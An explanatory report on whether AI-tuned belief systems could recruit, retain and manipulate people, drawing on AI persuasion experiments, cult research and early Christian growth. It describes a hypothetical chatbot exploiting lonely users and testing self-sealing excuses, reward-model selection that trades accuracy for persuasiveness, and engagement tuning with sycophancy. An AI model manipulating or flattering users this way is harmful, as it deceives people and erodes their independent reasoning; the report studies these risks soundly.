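# Engineered ideologies: can AI-made belief systems spread, hold loyalty and undermine epistemic autonomy?

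## What is an engineered ideological system, and what would have to be true for it to be dangerous?

An engineered ideological system is a body of beliefs, values and practices that someone has tuned so that people adopt it, pass it on and stay loyal to it. Missionaries and party strategists have long attempted something like this, but with slow and patchy information about what worked. Artificial intelligence (AI) might change this, because a chatbot can hold persuasive conversations with thousands of people at once while other software measures what each conversation achieved. Writers on AI risk were warning about such persuasion tools by 2021.

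Suppose a movement of five thousand people teaches that the banking system will soon collapse and that members should prepare together. Each member is asked to give a tenth of their income to a common fund. Newcomers meet the movement through a chatbot, which asks about their worries and invites them to a weekly meeting. Members take their doubts to the same chatbot. A program records who joins, pays and leaves, and compares the wording each person saw. Conversations that open with loneliness recruit more people than those that open with money, so the program opens with loneliness more often. In spring, a bank failure that the doctrine predicted does not happen. The program tries four explanations on four groups of doubters and keeps the one after which the fewest people leave. It says that the movement's preparations frightened the banks into acting more responsibly. This makes the belief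 self-sealing, meaning that evidence against it is treated as further proof. By the end of the year, the doctrine has changed in forty places, and no member has read all the changes.

Milder versions of some of these parts exist. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes American midterm campaigns that use AI agents to text voters. One vendor's system scores each voter from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to work for the campaign), and the campaign uses the score to decide whom to contact again. But the campaign supplies the agent's material, and the system doesn't use the scores to rewrite the candidate's positions. To get from there to the imaginary movement, AI would have to search for ideas that spread well, whether or not they are true. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI could do this, and calls the results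 "viral ideologies". It argues that people used to suffer practical consequences for badly wrong beliefs, and that this check may weaken as beliefs matter less to survival. This is conjecture, and the paper expects AI's overall effect on human reasoning to be positive.

### The terms

An ideology is a set of beliefs and values, shared by a group, that is as much about what to do as about what is true. A forecast of a banking collapse is only a belief, but combined with a common fund and a weekly meeting it becomes an ideology. This report uses the term neutrally, so liberalism and environmentalism also count as ideologies.

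Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs or choices by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. For example, a member is persuading when they show a friend a bank's published accounts and argue from them that the bank is weak. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) makes the same distinction and says that manipulation skips this process by deceiving people. It is more useful to define manipulation slightly more widely, as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, often covertly. If the chatbot's logs show that one man writes late at night after quarrels with his wife, and the program saves its invitations for those nights, it is manipulating him even if every sentence he reads is true.

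Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts by whether they stress trickery, pressure or the bypassing of reason, and gives counterexamples to each. Nagging and guilt trips are hard to fit into a definition of manipulation as hidden influence, since the target can usually see what is going on.

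Coercion is easier to recognise. According to *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion* (Anderson, 2010), most philosophers since the 1960s have followed Robert Nozick in treating it, roughly, as the use of threats to put pressure on another person's will. The movement would coerce a member if it threatened to publish his private confessions unless he stayed. Treating him coldly at the weekly meeting would not count, at least in the narrower sense used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, which excludes mere disapproval and emotional manipulation.

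Loyalty is commitment that lasts despite contrary evidence, personal sacrifice and rival offers. A member is loyal if she still pays into her group's fund after two years, even though one of its predictions failed, she was unemployed for a while and a friendlier group invited her to join. Someone who ticks "strongly agree" after a ten-minute conversation may become loyal, but has not yet faced any of those tests.

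Epistemic autonomy is a person's ability to form, test and revise beliefs through their own reasoning, including reasoned trust in others. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes this as a loop in which people check claims against evidence, run into counterexamples and revise their conclusions in light of new information and what others tell them. A woman who cannot audit a bank herself exercises epistemic autonomy when she relies on an accountant with a good record and would drop the accountant if that record went bad. She may still end up wrong, while a member of the movement who has lost the ability to question a belief lacks autonomy about it even if the belief is true. Theories of autonomy disagree about where reasoned trust ends and dependence begins.

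### Who or what does the tuning

In the simplest case, a human designer uses AI as a tool to create such a system, choosing a doctrine to win converts, votes or money. Political consultants do a lawful, everyday version of this work. One Democratic firm told CBS News that it had trained an AI agent in deep canvassing, a technique built on long, sympathetic listening, and that it could also set the agent to persuade. A human designer can be questioned or sued, and leaves evidence such as instructions, training data and contracts.

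A company that deliberately tunes its chatbot for engagement could produce an ideology as a by-product, even with no doctrine to spread. The tuning favours replies after which users come back. Suppose that users who believe they share a secret mission with the chatbot return more often than other users. The tuning will then favour replies that encourage this belief, although nobody at the company holds it or has heard of it. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user whatever the truth, could strengthen the same process.

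Some belief systems emerge without anyone intending them. An odd idea comes up in conversations with chatbots, users post the exchanges, other users imitate them, and the versions people like to copy outlast the rest. Spiralism, a loose set of quasi-mystical beliefs that took shape among chatbot users, is a possible example. Such a system is not strictly engineered, but it matters because copying and selection can give a doctrine the same features a designer would. Long before computers, beliefs about witches spread through early modern Europe and led to tens of thousands of executions, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recounts.

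A reader may be unable to tell a message's origin from the message alone, and the remedies depend on the origin. Disclosure rules for campaigns could constrain a designer, and a company could change what it measures. Neither remedy would do much about a belief system that users pass among themselves.

### Scores and intentions

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by repeatedly predicting a small piece of text and adding it to what is already there. At this stage it can continue a sermon or a recipe about equally well. Developers then apply post-training, which is further training that shapes how the model behaves, including whether it answers questions, how polite it is and what it refuses to do. Post-training, or written instructions from whoever deploys the model, can also give it a persona, a stable character that it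 takes on in conversation. The persona can stay the same while the content changes, so members of the imaginary movement would go on talking to the same kindly guide through all forty revisions of the doctrine.

A reward model is a post-training tool, a second model that scores the outputs of the first. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, built one for persuasion as part of three experiments with almost 77,000 British adults. They trained it on 56,283 conversations in which a chatbot argued a political position and the participant reported an opinion before and after. It learned to predict, at any point in a conversation, how far the participant's belief would move. When it was used, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest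 predicted effect.

The method made conversations with open-source chatbots 2.32 percentage points more persuasive, but lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The researchers scored replies on belief change, so a reply with a wrong figure in it could still score well. The false claims do not seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. When the researchers explicitly told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

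Optimising for a score differs from intending a result. A person who intends to deceive can give up that aim on seeing the damage, but an optimisation process keeps whatever scored higher, including side effects the score doesn't measure. The program behind the imaginary movement has no view about banks and no wish to exploit lonely people. It would still exploit them, as reliably as if someone had planned it, for as long as they joined at a higher rate than other people.

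### How researchers report a change of mind

A typical experiment asks people how far they agree with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, and compares people who talked to a persuasive chatbot with a control group who didn't. The control group is needed because answers also change for other reasons. If the chatbot group averages 58 and the control group averages 50, the effect is 8 points. Simon compares a 10-point shift to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. An average shift of 10 points could mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in five moved by 50 and the rest didn't move.

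"Percentage points" can also refer to a different quantity, the share of people who change their answer to a yes-or-no question. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports both measures for a set of election experiments. Opposition supporters in Canada and Poland moved by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale, and roughly one respondent in ten changed how they intended to vote. In the United States, supporters of Donald Trump moved almost four points towards Kamala Harris, and about one respondent in 25 switched. The two measures are similar here but need not be. David Rand, a senior author of the research, added that intending to vote a certain way is not the same as doing so.

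To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread around the average. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations about conspiracy theories, reports shifts in both points and standard deviations. Belief fell by 11.85 points, or 0.59 standard deviations, in one version of the conversation, and by 9.10 points, or 0.46 standard deviations, in another. One standard deviation was therefore about 20 points. If answers follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.59 standard deviations leaves the average participant less convinced than about 72 percent of the group had been at the start.

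The choice of unit affects how large the gap between two effects looks. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about eleven times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the quiet chatbot moved answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation moved them by 21.

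Any such figure also needs to specify how long after persuasion the effect was measured, because the effect can fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants after a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained.

### Five claims

An engineered ideological system becomes a serious danger, in the form that people worry about, only if all of the following are true:

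1. AI can change minds. Survey experiments with control groups test this.
2. The change can harden into loyalty. Testing this takes months of follow-up, and some cost or temptation that gives people a reason to leave.
3. Converts pass it on. Here researchers have to trace who recruited whom, or who shared what.
4. All this happens outside experiments, among people whom nobody has paid to listen.
5. The process bypasses people's reasoning. This takes a theory of what reasoning is as well as experiments on which ingredients of a conversation do the work.

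Each claim needs its own evidence. Someone who gave each claim a 50 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would put the chance that all of them are true at about 3 percent. People can still be harmed if only some of the claims are true. A chatbot that persuades people without winning their loyalty might change the result of a close vote, and a loyal group that never grows can seriously harm its own members.

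The case for the first claim is already strong. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, summarises the most striking result, from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), in which AI models moved people's views about 5 points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives a reason to doubt that the same models could make committed believers. In that study, the AI was told either to weaken or to strengthen views that participants already held. It lowered their confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could raise it. Weakening a belief and strengthening one may be different skills. A movement could use AI to detach people from rival creeds and still need meetings, friends and shared sacrifice to keep them.

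Whether a belief system can keep spreading from person to person depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new adherents that each adherent brings in. If R is 0.8, a hundred converts recruit 80 people, who recruit 64, and recruitment dies out after about 400 recruits. If R is 1.2, the same hundred recruit 120, who recruit 144, and the movement grows until it runs short of willing people. Software that recruits directly can keep a movement growing even when R is below 1, but only while somebody pays to run it.

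Experiments also skip the step of getting people to receive a message, which real recruiters can't avoid. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates receiving a message from accepting it, and paid participants have in effect already agreed to receive it. One congressional campaign described by CBS News sent 23,000 texts, and about 400 of them, or 1.7 percent, led to a conversation. If each conversation moved the voter by 10 points, as in a successful experiment, and the unanswered texts did nothing, the average shift across everyone the campaign texted would be 0.17 points.

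Some of the best evidence that AI changes minds suggests that it does so by engaging people's reason rather than bypassing it. In *Just the Facts*, the researchers told one version of the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, and it did far worse than every other version. Changing minds with evidence looks more like persuasion than manipulation, at least when the facts are sound. But a person who reasons carefully from a false figure can still be misled, and the most persuasive systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested tended to supply more false figures. Concealing the AI's aim seems to have added little in the conspiracy study, since participants who knew beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them changed their minds about as much as the others.

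## How have ideologies spread and kept their members without AI?

How fast a movement grows by word of mouth depends on how many people each adherent approaches, how often an approach succeeds, and how long the adherent keeps at it. The product of these is the reproduction number:

R = contacts per year × chance of converting each contact × years an adherent stays active

Suppose that each adherent of a new faith approaches 20 people a year and converts 1 percent of them, or one person every five years. If adherents stay active for four years on average, R, the average number of people each adherent converts, is 20 × 0.01 × 4 = 0.8, and the faith declines. If they stay for six years, R is 1.2 and it grows. Loyalty therefore helps a faith spread even when its members convert people at the same yearly rate.

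If the same share of members leaves each year, the same figures also show how fast each faith grows or shrinks. In the six-year faith, a hundred adherents bring in 20 recruits a year while about 17 drop out, so membership rises by a little over 3 percent a year, or about 40 percent a decade. In the four-year faith, 20 join and 25 drop out, so membership falls by about 40 percent a decade. An outsider could hardly tell the two faiths apart in the first year or two.

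Forty percent a decade is also the rate that the sociologist Rodney Stark proposed for early Christianity in *The Rise of Christianity* (1996). *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts his argument that steady exponential growth took the sect from perhaps a thousand people in the year 40 to some 6 million, a tenth of the Roman Empire, by 300. Earlier scholars had assumed mass conversions because they couldn't see how else it could have grown so much. At 40 percent a decade, 1,000 Christians become about 7,500 by the year 100, 218,000 by 200 and 6.3 million by 300. *The Rate of Christian Growth*, a post on the historian Bart Ehrman's blog, explains that every ten Christians had to win over only four more people between them in ten years. Someone born in the year 40 who lived to sixty would have seen the sect reach a few thousand people in an empire of about 60 million.

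Stark's figure of 1,000 Christians in the year 40 is a guess, because nobody counted them. Another post on Ehrman's blog, *Playing with the Numbers of Christians*, starts from about 20 followers, as the New Testament suggests. Reaching 6 million by 312 would then require growth of 56 percent a decade. *How Fast Did Early Christianity Grow* reports that specialists in early Christianity faulted Stark for using ancient sources uncritically. A faith whose members have large families can also grow without converting anyone. Still, Stark's calculation shows that ordinary rates of conversion could have been enough to produce Christianity's growth. He compared it with the Mormon church, which grew at about 43 percent a decade.

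### Ideas as parasites

The biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that tunes, fashions and beliefs evolve much as genes do, and called the unit that gets copied a meme. A gene can spread without benefiting the animal that carries it, as long as it makes more copies than its rivals. Memetics, the field that grew out of this idea, applies the same reasoning to doctrines. A duty to preach exposes more people to a doctrine, and a threat of hell for those who leave keeps members in it longer. Perhaps no founder planned either feature, and doctrines that happened to include them ended up with more adherents.

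The philosopher Maarten Boudry and the historian Steije Hofhuis defend a limited version of this in *Parasites of the Mind* (2018). They accept that most of culture is useful to the people who carry it, but argue that some belief systems spread even though they harm their believers. Their main example is the witch persecutions of early modern Europe. Interrogators tortured suspects until they named accomplices, then tortured the accomplices into confessing too, and each confession seemed to confirm that witches were everywhere. Boudry and Hofhuis argue that the persecutions brought little benefit to anyone, including the authorities who ran them.

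The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues in *An Objection to the Memetic Approach to Culture* (2000) that ideas stay stable because of what people already have in their heads, rather than because people copy them the way cells copy genes. If ten people in turn glance at the previous person's drawing and redraw it from memory, little of a meaningless scribble will be left by the end. A five-pointed star will survive, because each person recognises it and corrects the last person's mistakes. On this view, a doctrine that doesn't fit what is already there will drift as its hearers rebuild it into something they find more natural. A designer could then launch any doctrine but couldn't count on it arriving intact.

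Sperber's colleague Hugo Mercier goes further in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people are hard to fool because they check claims against what they already believe and how far they trust the speaker. Nazi radio propaganda, for example, stirred up antisemitism where it was already common and seems to have backfired where it was rare. Mercier also thinks that many false beliefs have little effect on what people do. One American who believed that a Washington pizzeria was hiding a child abuse ring responded by giving it a one-star review, although another went there with a rifle.

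Mercier is probably right that conversion is rare, so 1 percent is a reasonable figure for the example above. But even if people reject 99 doctrines in a hundred, selection can still act on the ones they accept. Those can differ in how long they last and how many recruits they bring in, and over time the ones that spread best will crowd out the rest. Selection doesn't need exact copies, as long as the features that help a doctrine spread survive the retelling. The witch trials are a harder case for Mercier than the pizzeria, because thousands of people acted on their belief in witches, with grave consequences.

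### Friends before doctrine

In the early 1960s John Lofland and Rodney Stark spent months watching a tiny group in California try to convert people to the belief that the world was about to be transformed. The group, whose name they disguised, was an early American mission of the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon had founded in Korea in 1954. *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965) describes the typical convert as someone under strain who was used to looking for religious answers, was dissatisfied with the ones on offer, and met the group at a turning point such as a divorce or a lost job. Far more people fitted that description than joined. Those who joined had also formed a close bond with a member, had few outside friends to argue against the group, and then spent a great deal of time with it. Some grew fond of the members before they accepted the theology.

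In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter used questionnaires to follow 104 people through Unification Church workshops that lasted up to 21 days. After the first two days 71 percent dropped out, and 9 percent eventually joined. Galanter compared the joiners with people who stayed past the first weekend but later left. The two groups accepted the church's creed to the same degree and felt equally close to its members, but the joiners had weaker personal ties outside the church. Only about nine people joined, so this is weak evidence by itself, though it agrees with Lofland and Stark's earlier observations.

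Mormon missionaries kept better records. In *Networks of Faith* (1980), Stark and William Bainbridge reported that missionaries in Washington State converted about one person in a thousand by knocking on doors. When the first meeting took place in the home of a Mormon friend, about half converted. The comparison exaggerates the effect of friendship, because a member who hosts such a meeting has usually prepared the guest for months and chosen the friend most likely to convert. Even if this preparation and selection explain nine-tenths of the gap, a first meeting in a friend's home is still about fifty times as effective as knocking on doors.

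However, a movement that recruits through friendship can run out of people to recruit. New converts know many outsiders, but they know fewer as they spend more of their time with fellow members. Stark concluded that a movement keeps growing only if its members keep making friends outside it, yet many movements hold on to members by limiting their friendships with outsiders.

### Reach is not the same as spread

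On the internet, a single post can reach more people in an afternoon than a missionary meets in a lifetime. If each reader passed it on to a few others, the formula would give enormous growth. Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein looked for such chains, which they call cascades, in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012). They traced who had picked up what from whom on seven online services, including a messaging platform, a game and a microblogging site. The vast majority of cascades were small and ended within one step of the person who started them. Even the largest often consisted mostly of people who had picked the item up directly from one of a few very prominent accounts.

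Goel, Watts and two other colleagues then studied a billion postings and repostings on Twitter in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (2016). Some popular items spread through many generations of sharing, but an item's popularity usually depended on the size of its single largest broadcast. Most things people call viral have therefore spread more like a newspaper story than like influenza. For almost everything people post, R is far below 1, and an item usually reaches a large audience when someone with a large audience posts it.

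These studies measured sharing, which is quick and requires no commitment. Adopting an ideology is riskier, and the sociologist Damon Centola argues that people want confirmation from several others before taking such a step. Centola tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). The 1,528 participants joined an online health community, which gave each of them a few anonymous "health buddies" and emailed them whenever a buddy signed up to a health forum. In some networks, a person's buddies were also linked to one another, while in others the links were random, which let news cross the whole network in a few steps.

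In Centola's experiment, 54 percent of people in the clustered networks signed up for a free health forum, against 38 percent in the random ones, and the behaviour spread about four times as fast. If one exposure were enough, the random networks should have done better. People in clusters were more likely to hear from a second and third buddy, and the extra messages made them more likely to sign up. Joining a religion is a much larger step than joining a health forum. If anything, larger steps should require more sources, although the experiment didn't test that.

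The formula doesn't account for this because it treats 20 contacts as 20 separate chances. If everyone needs to hear from at least two people they trust, a recruiter who approaches 20 strangers in 20 towns may convert nobody, while a few members who all know the same five people might convert several of them. Congregations and party branches let people hear the same message from several people they trust, unlike a large mailing list.

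### The price of belonging

Some of the longest-lived movements forbid drinking, prescribe odd clothes and take a good part of their members' income. Such demands put recruits off, but the economist Laurence Iannaccone explained in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) how they can also strengthen a group. A congregation produces things that members enjoy together, such as singing, company and help in hard times. People can enjoy these while contributing little, but each half-hearted member makes them a bit worse for the others. Strict demands drive such people away. The demands also make life outside less attractive to those who stay, because members who can't drink or dance have less to do in their free time except see each other. Iannaccone adds that a church that asks for too much will lose people it could have kept.

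In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler counted the demands that 83 nineteenth-century American communes made of their members, such as giving up alcohol, private property or contact with outsiders. Among the 30 religious communes, those that demanded more lasted longer, but the number of demands made no difference among the 53 secular ones. Sosis and Bressler suggest that a sacrifice binds people only if they regard it as sacred, because otherwise they start asking whether it is worth the trouble. The evidence is only a correlation, and longer-lived communes also had more time to add rules and leave records of them, though it is hard to see why that would affect only the religious ones.

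In the formula, strictness lowers the chance of conversion but lengthens membership. A rule that cuts the chance of conversion from 1 percent to half a percent raises R only if it more than doubles the average stay. If Iannaccone is right, this is easier than it sounds, because the people the rule puts off are mostly those who would have left early anyway. His argument also suggests that any doctrine people can pick up alone at a keyboard may have difficulty keeping them, because holding it requires no sacrifice and no fellow member would see them make one.

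### When the prophecy fails

Members may also stay because their doctrine explains away any evidence against it. Boudry and Hofhuis call the extreme case an epistemic black hole, a theory about a hidden agent that covers its own tracks. If a theory says that conspirators are powerful enough to destroy the evidence, its believers will expect evidence to be missing and can dismiss any contrary evidence as planted. Boudry and Hofhuis see the same pattern in beliefs about a deceiving Satan and, more controversially, in Freud's theory of the unconscious, which treats a patient's denial as a sign that the analyst was right. They think believers can work out these defences for themselves once a theory includes an agent that hides, so nobody has to invent them on purpose.

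Failed predictions are the hardest test of such a doctrine. The best-known study is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), for which Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter infiltrated a small group near Chicago that expected a great flood in December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucers. They reported that when neither came, the believers grew more fervent and began to seek converts. Textbooks repeated this for decades. But when Thomas Kelly read Festinger's newly opened papers for *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), he found that the group had sought converts well before the date and fell apart soon after it, that its leader recanted, and that the researchers had interfered, even fabricating psychic messages.

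In a less dramatic case, early members of the Unification Church expected a great change in 1967. Nothing obvious happened, and long-standing members told the sociologist Eileen Barker that several left disappointed. On New Year's Day 1968 the church's founder, Sun Myung Moon, announced that his wife had completed a seven-year course, that the couple could now stand as the "True Parents", and that 1967 had mattered because it ended the first seven years of their marriage. Barker (2018) writes in *The Unification Church* that the date now means nothing to most members.

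In such cases, members who can't accept the new explanation probably leave, and the rest stay. The group as a whole then becomes more convinced, even if no individual does. A self-sealing doctrine may therefore be less effective at changing minds than it appears, and the movement still loses members each time it offers a new explanation. But those who stay are the most likely to accept the next one.

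### The brainwashing dispute

In November 1978 more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana, most of them after swallowing cyanide. Not all of them chose to die, since nearly 300 were under seventeen and several people were shot dead as they tried to escape. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, describes how the public came to see mind control as the only possible explanation, and to apply it to every unusual religion. In a survey of Washington residents two months after the deaths, a researcher included the name of an invented cult. One person in ten said they had heard of it, and over a quarter said they disapproved of it.

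After the Communist victory of 1949, China's new government put prisoners and intellectuals through "thought reform", a programme of group study, criticism and forced confession. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people who had been through it. His book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) sets out eight features for judging any such environment. The most basic is milieu control, which means controlling everything people hear, read and say and, as far as possible, what they tell themselves. Leaders also stage events to seem spontaneous, divide the world into the pure and the impure, and demand endless confession. They treat the doctrine as sacred and also as exact science. They use stock phrases to cut off argument; in China, people used the phrase "bourgeois mentality" to dismiss anyone who wanted to look at both sides. Members must trust the doctrine over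 their own experience when the two conflict, and the group decides who has a right to exist.

Lifton's own cases are less alarming than this list. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* describes a student called Hu, whose instructors at a "revolutionary university" told him to denounce his father, a landlord. Hu wrote that his father's kindness to the peasants had been worse than cruelty, because it propped up the ruling class. He later said that he had written his final statement out of fear, and that after using the official phrases for so long he couldn't tell which of them he believed. Within months he had slipped across the border to Hong Kong. The programme had made him comply and confused him badly, but it hadn't made him loyal. Lifton says Hu was unusual, and many of his younger classmates seemed to feel closer to the government afterwards.

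In the 1970s some American psychologists and psychiatrists began to apply brainwashing theory to new religions that did not imprison their members. They argued that psychological pressure could be as effective as physical force, or more so. Some desperate parents hired "deprogrammers", who kidnapped adult converts and held them until they gave up their faith. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, James T. Richardson objects that the early studies had found compliance more often than lasting belief, and that Lifton gave details on only 11 of his 40 subjects. Barker's review adds that supporters of the theory relied heavily on former members, especially those who had been deprogrammed, and that people who had left on their own tended to be much less hostile.

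To find out how often the alleged technique worked, Barker followed more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential Unification Church workshop in the London area in 1979 (*Stepping out of the ivory tower*, 2011). Ninety percent didn't join. Most of those who did left of their own accord within two years, and fewer than 4 percent of the original group were still members in 1981. These people had already accepted an invitation to spend days among believers, so people whom members stopped in the street must have joined at a far lower rate.

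| Stage | Barker, London, 1979 | Galanter, United States |
|---|---|---|
| People followed | over 1,000 | 104 |
| Did not join | 90% | 91% |
| Joined | about 10% | 9% |
| Still members about two years later | under 4% | not measured |

When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Unification Church members, the chair of an anti-cult group said that he knew of hundreds who had joined. They could both be right. If 100 people join each year and stay for a year and a half on average, membership settles at 150, while the total who have ever joined keeps rising. In a movement of constant size, R is 1 by definition. Young members gave up careers to hand out leaflets and sell flowers for long hours, and on these rough figures their work did little more than replace the people who left. Other movements also had high turnover. Richardson notes that more than 57,000 people joined The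 Family, formerly the Children of God, over 25 years, and that about 3,000 adult members remained.

Defenders of the theory replied that no serious author had ever called the technique infallible, and that keeping almost 4 percent of the guests at a short workshop is remarkable when membership means giving up one's whole way of life. The reply has some force. Barker's figures refute the claim, which parents were hearing at the time, that the methods were almost impossible to resist or reverse, but they can't show what was happening to the few who stayed. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in *Exit Cost Analysis* (1998) that brainwashing, if it exists, is a way of keeping members and has little to do with recruiting them, so researchers had been studying the wrong stage. On this account, a group gradually makes leaving more painful. Someone who has handed over her savings, dropped her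 old friends and married the man her leader chose has a lot to lose, and she may come to feel that she couldn't live outside. Whether the group wrongs her by doing this is a separate, moral question.

The American Psychological Association (APA) could have settled the matter in the mid-1980s but didn't. It set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control (DIMPAC), led by the psychologist Margaret Singer. The draft *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986) estimated that the United States had about 3,000 cultic groups and that at least ten million Americans had been involved with one, if only briefly, in the previous decade and a half. The task force claimed that thousands of people had been seriously harmed, but acknowledged that no reliable data existed for comparing harm in religious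 cults with harm in the rest of society.

Most members of the responsible board initially thought the draft was a good report, according to Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*. Two outside reviewers then criticised it. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi wrote that psychologists knew little about techniques of persuasion and control and should admit it, and that "brainwashing" explained nothing. Jeffrey Fisher wrote that the report was biased and relied on anecdotes and flawed research. In a memo on 11 May 1987, the board told the task force that the report lacked the scientific rigour and even-handedness that the association required. The American Psychological Association (1987) added in the memo that it didn't have enough information to take a position on the issue.

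Critics of the theory have often quoted the first statement and left out the second, and *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* objects that they treat the memo as a verdict on the theory. The association's conduct in court supports the objection, because it ultimately declined to endorse either side. In February 1987 it had signed a brief that attacked the theory of coercive persuasion and supported the Unification Church in a lawsuit by two former members. It withdrew six weeks later because the task force hadn't finished its work. In an internal account, Fowler and Bigg (1989) call the reasons procedural and say that the association never rejected the brief as inaccurate.

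## How well can AI change a person's mind in a conversation?

Experiments on AI persuasion randomly assign people to a persuasive chatbot or a control group, so differences between the groups can largely be attributed to the chatbot. Sociologists who studied new religions could only observe people who had chosen to attend, and couldn't know how those people would have turned out otherwise. The chatbots' effects range from about 2 points on a 100-point scale to more than 20, depending on the topic, the model and its instructions.

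### Four ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several methods, including the reward model they trained. They tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. People exchanged an average of seven rounds of messages with a chatbot over nine minutes, although they would have been paid even if they had stopped after two rounds. A typical version of the chatbot moved their views 9.4 points towards its position.

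Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model, which is how the researchers measure scale, added 1.59 points. Post-training could matter more. OpenAI released versions of GPT-4o in August 2024 and March 2025 that were probably the same size but had different post-training, and the later one was 3.5 points more persuasive. At 1.59 points per tenfold increase, a developer would need about 160 times as much computation to gain 3.5 points from scale alone.

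Post-training aimed at persuasion had mixed results. Training models to imitate 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no clear difference. Using the reward model to choose each reply from several drafts helped open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, but added only 0.63 points to commercial ones. The researchers suspect that commercial models write more uniform drafts, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. The method raised a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so a group that wanted a persuasive chatbot wouldn't need a large AI company's cooperation or have to follow its rules.

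The researchers also varied the prompt. The most effective of the eight they tried told the chatbot to use facts and evidence. Its effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic prompt that only said to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, did worse than the basic prompt. So did deep canvassing, the sympathetic listening technique that one Democratic firm taught its campaign agent. Giving some chatbots personal information about the participant, such as age, party and the reasons they gave for their opinion, added less than half a point.

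| Change | Effect before, in points | Gain, in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the computation | 10.6 | 1.59 | 15% |
| Reward model, open-source models | 7.3 | 2.32 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 | 6% |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 | 27% |
| Personal information | 8.5 | 0.43 | 5% |

The researchers estimate that an AI using the best combination of model, post-training, prompt and personal information would move the average person 15.9 points in a conversation, and someone who initially disagreed 26.1 points.

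### Why facts matter so much

A chatbot's persuasiveness depends largely on information density, the number of checkable claims it makes in a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues counted 466,769 such claims. Across the eight prompts they compared, each extra claim per conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness across everything they tested, and 75 percent among commercial models. The replies that the reward model selected for open-source models also contained more factual claims, although it had not been instructed to favour them.

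Hause Lin and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), which reports the Canadian, Polish and American election experiments. When they stopped the chatbot from citing facts and data, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland, according to Science in Poland.

People seem harder to persuade on subjects they already know well. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average effect of Lin's conversations about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris at 2 to 3 points. A similar experiment on legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts produced shifts of 10 points or more. Few Americans in 2024 still had much to learn about Trump, but many had probably never thought about psychedelics law. An unfamiliar doctrine might therefore be easier to argue for than a presidential candidate,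 at least until the listener hears the other side.

The more claims a chatbot made, the less accurate they tended to be. Across all of Hackenburg's conversations, 81 percent of claims were accurate. When prompted to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and only 62 percent were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, and 78 percent were accurate. The prompt to use facts therefore exposed people to at least twice as many true claims, but at least four times as many false ones. The most persuasive combination would make nearly seven false claims per conversation, compared with about one for a typical version.

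Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 factual claims about a minor policy runs out of true ones. Vargiu and Nai also report that in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though Lin's team had told them to stick to the facts.

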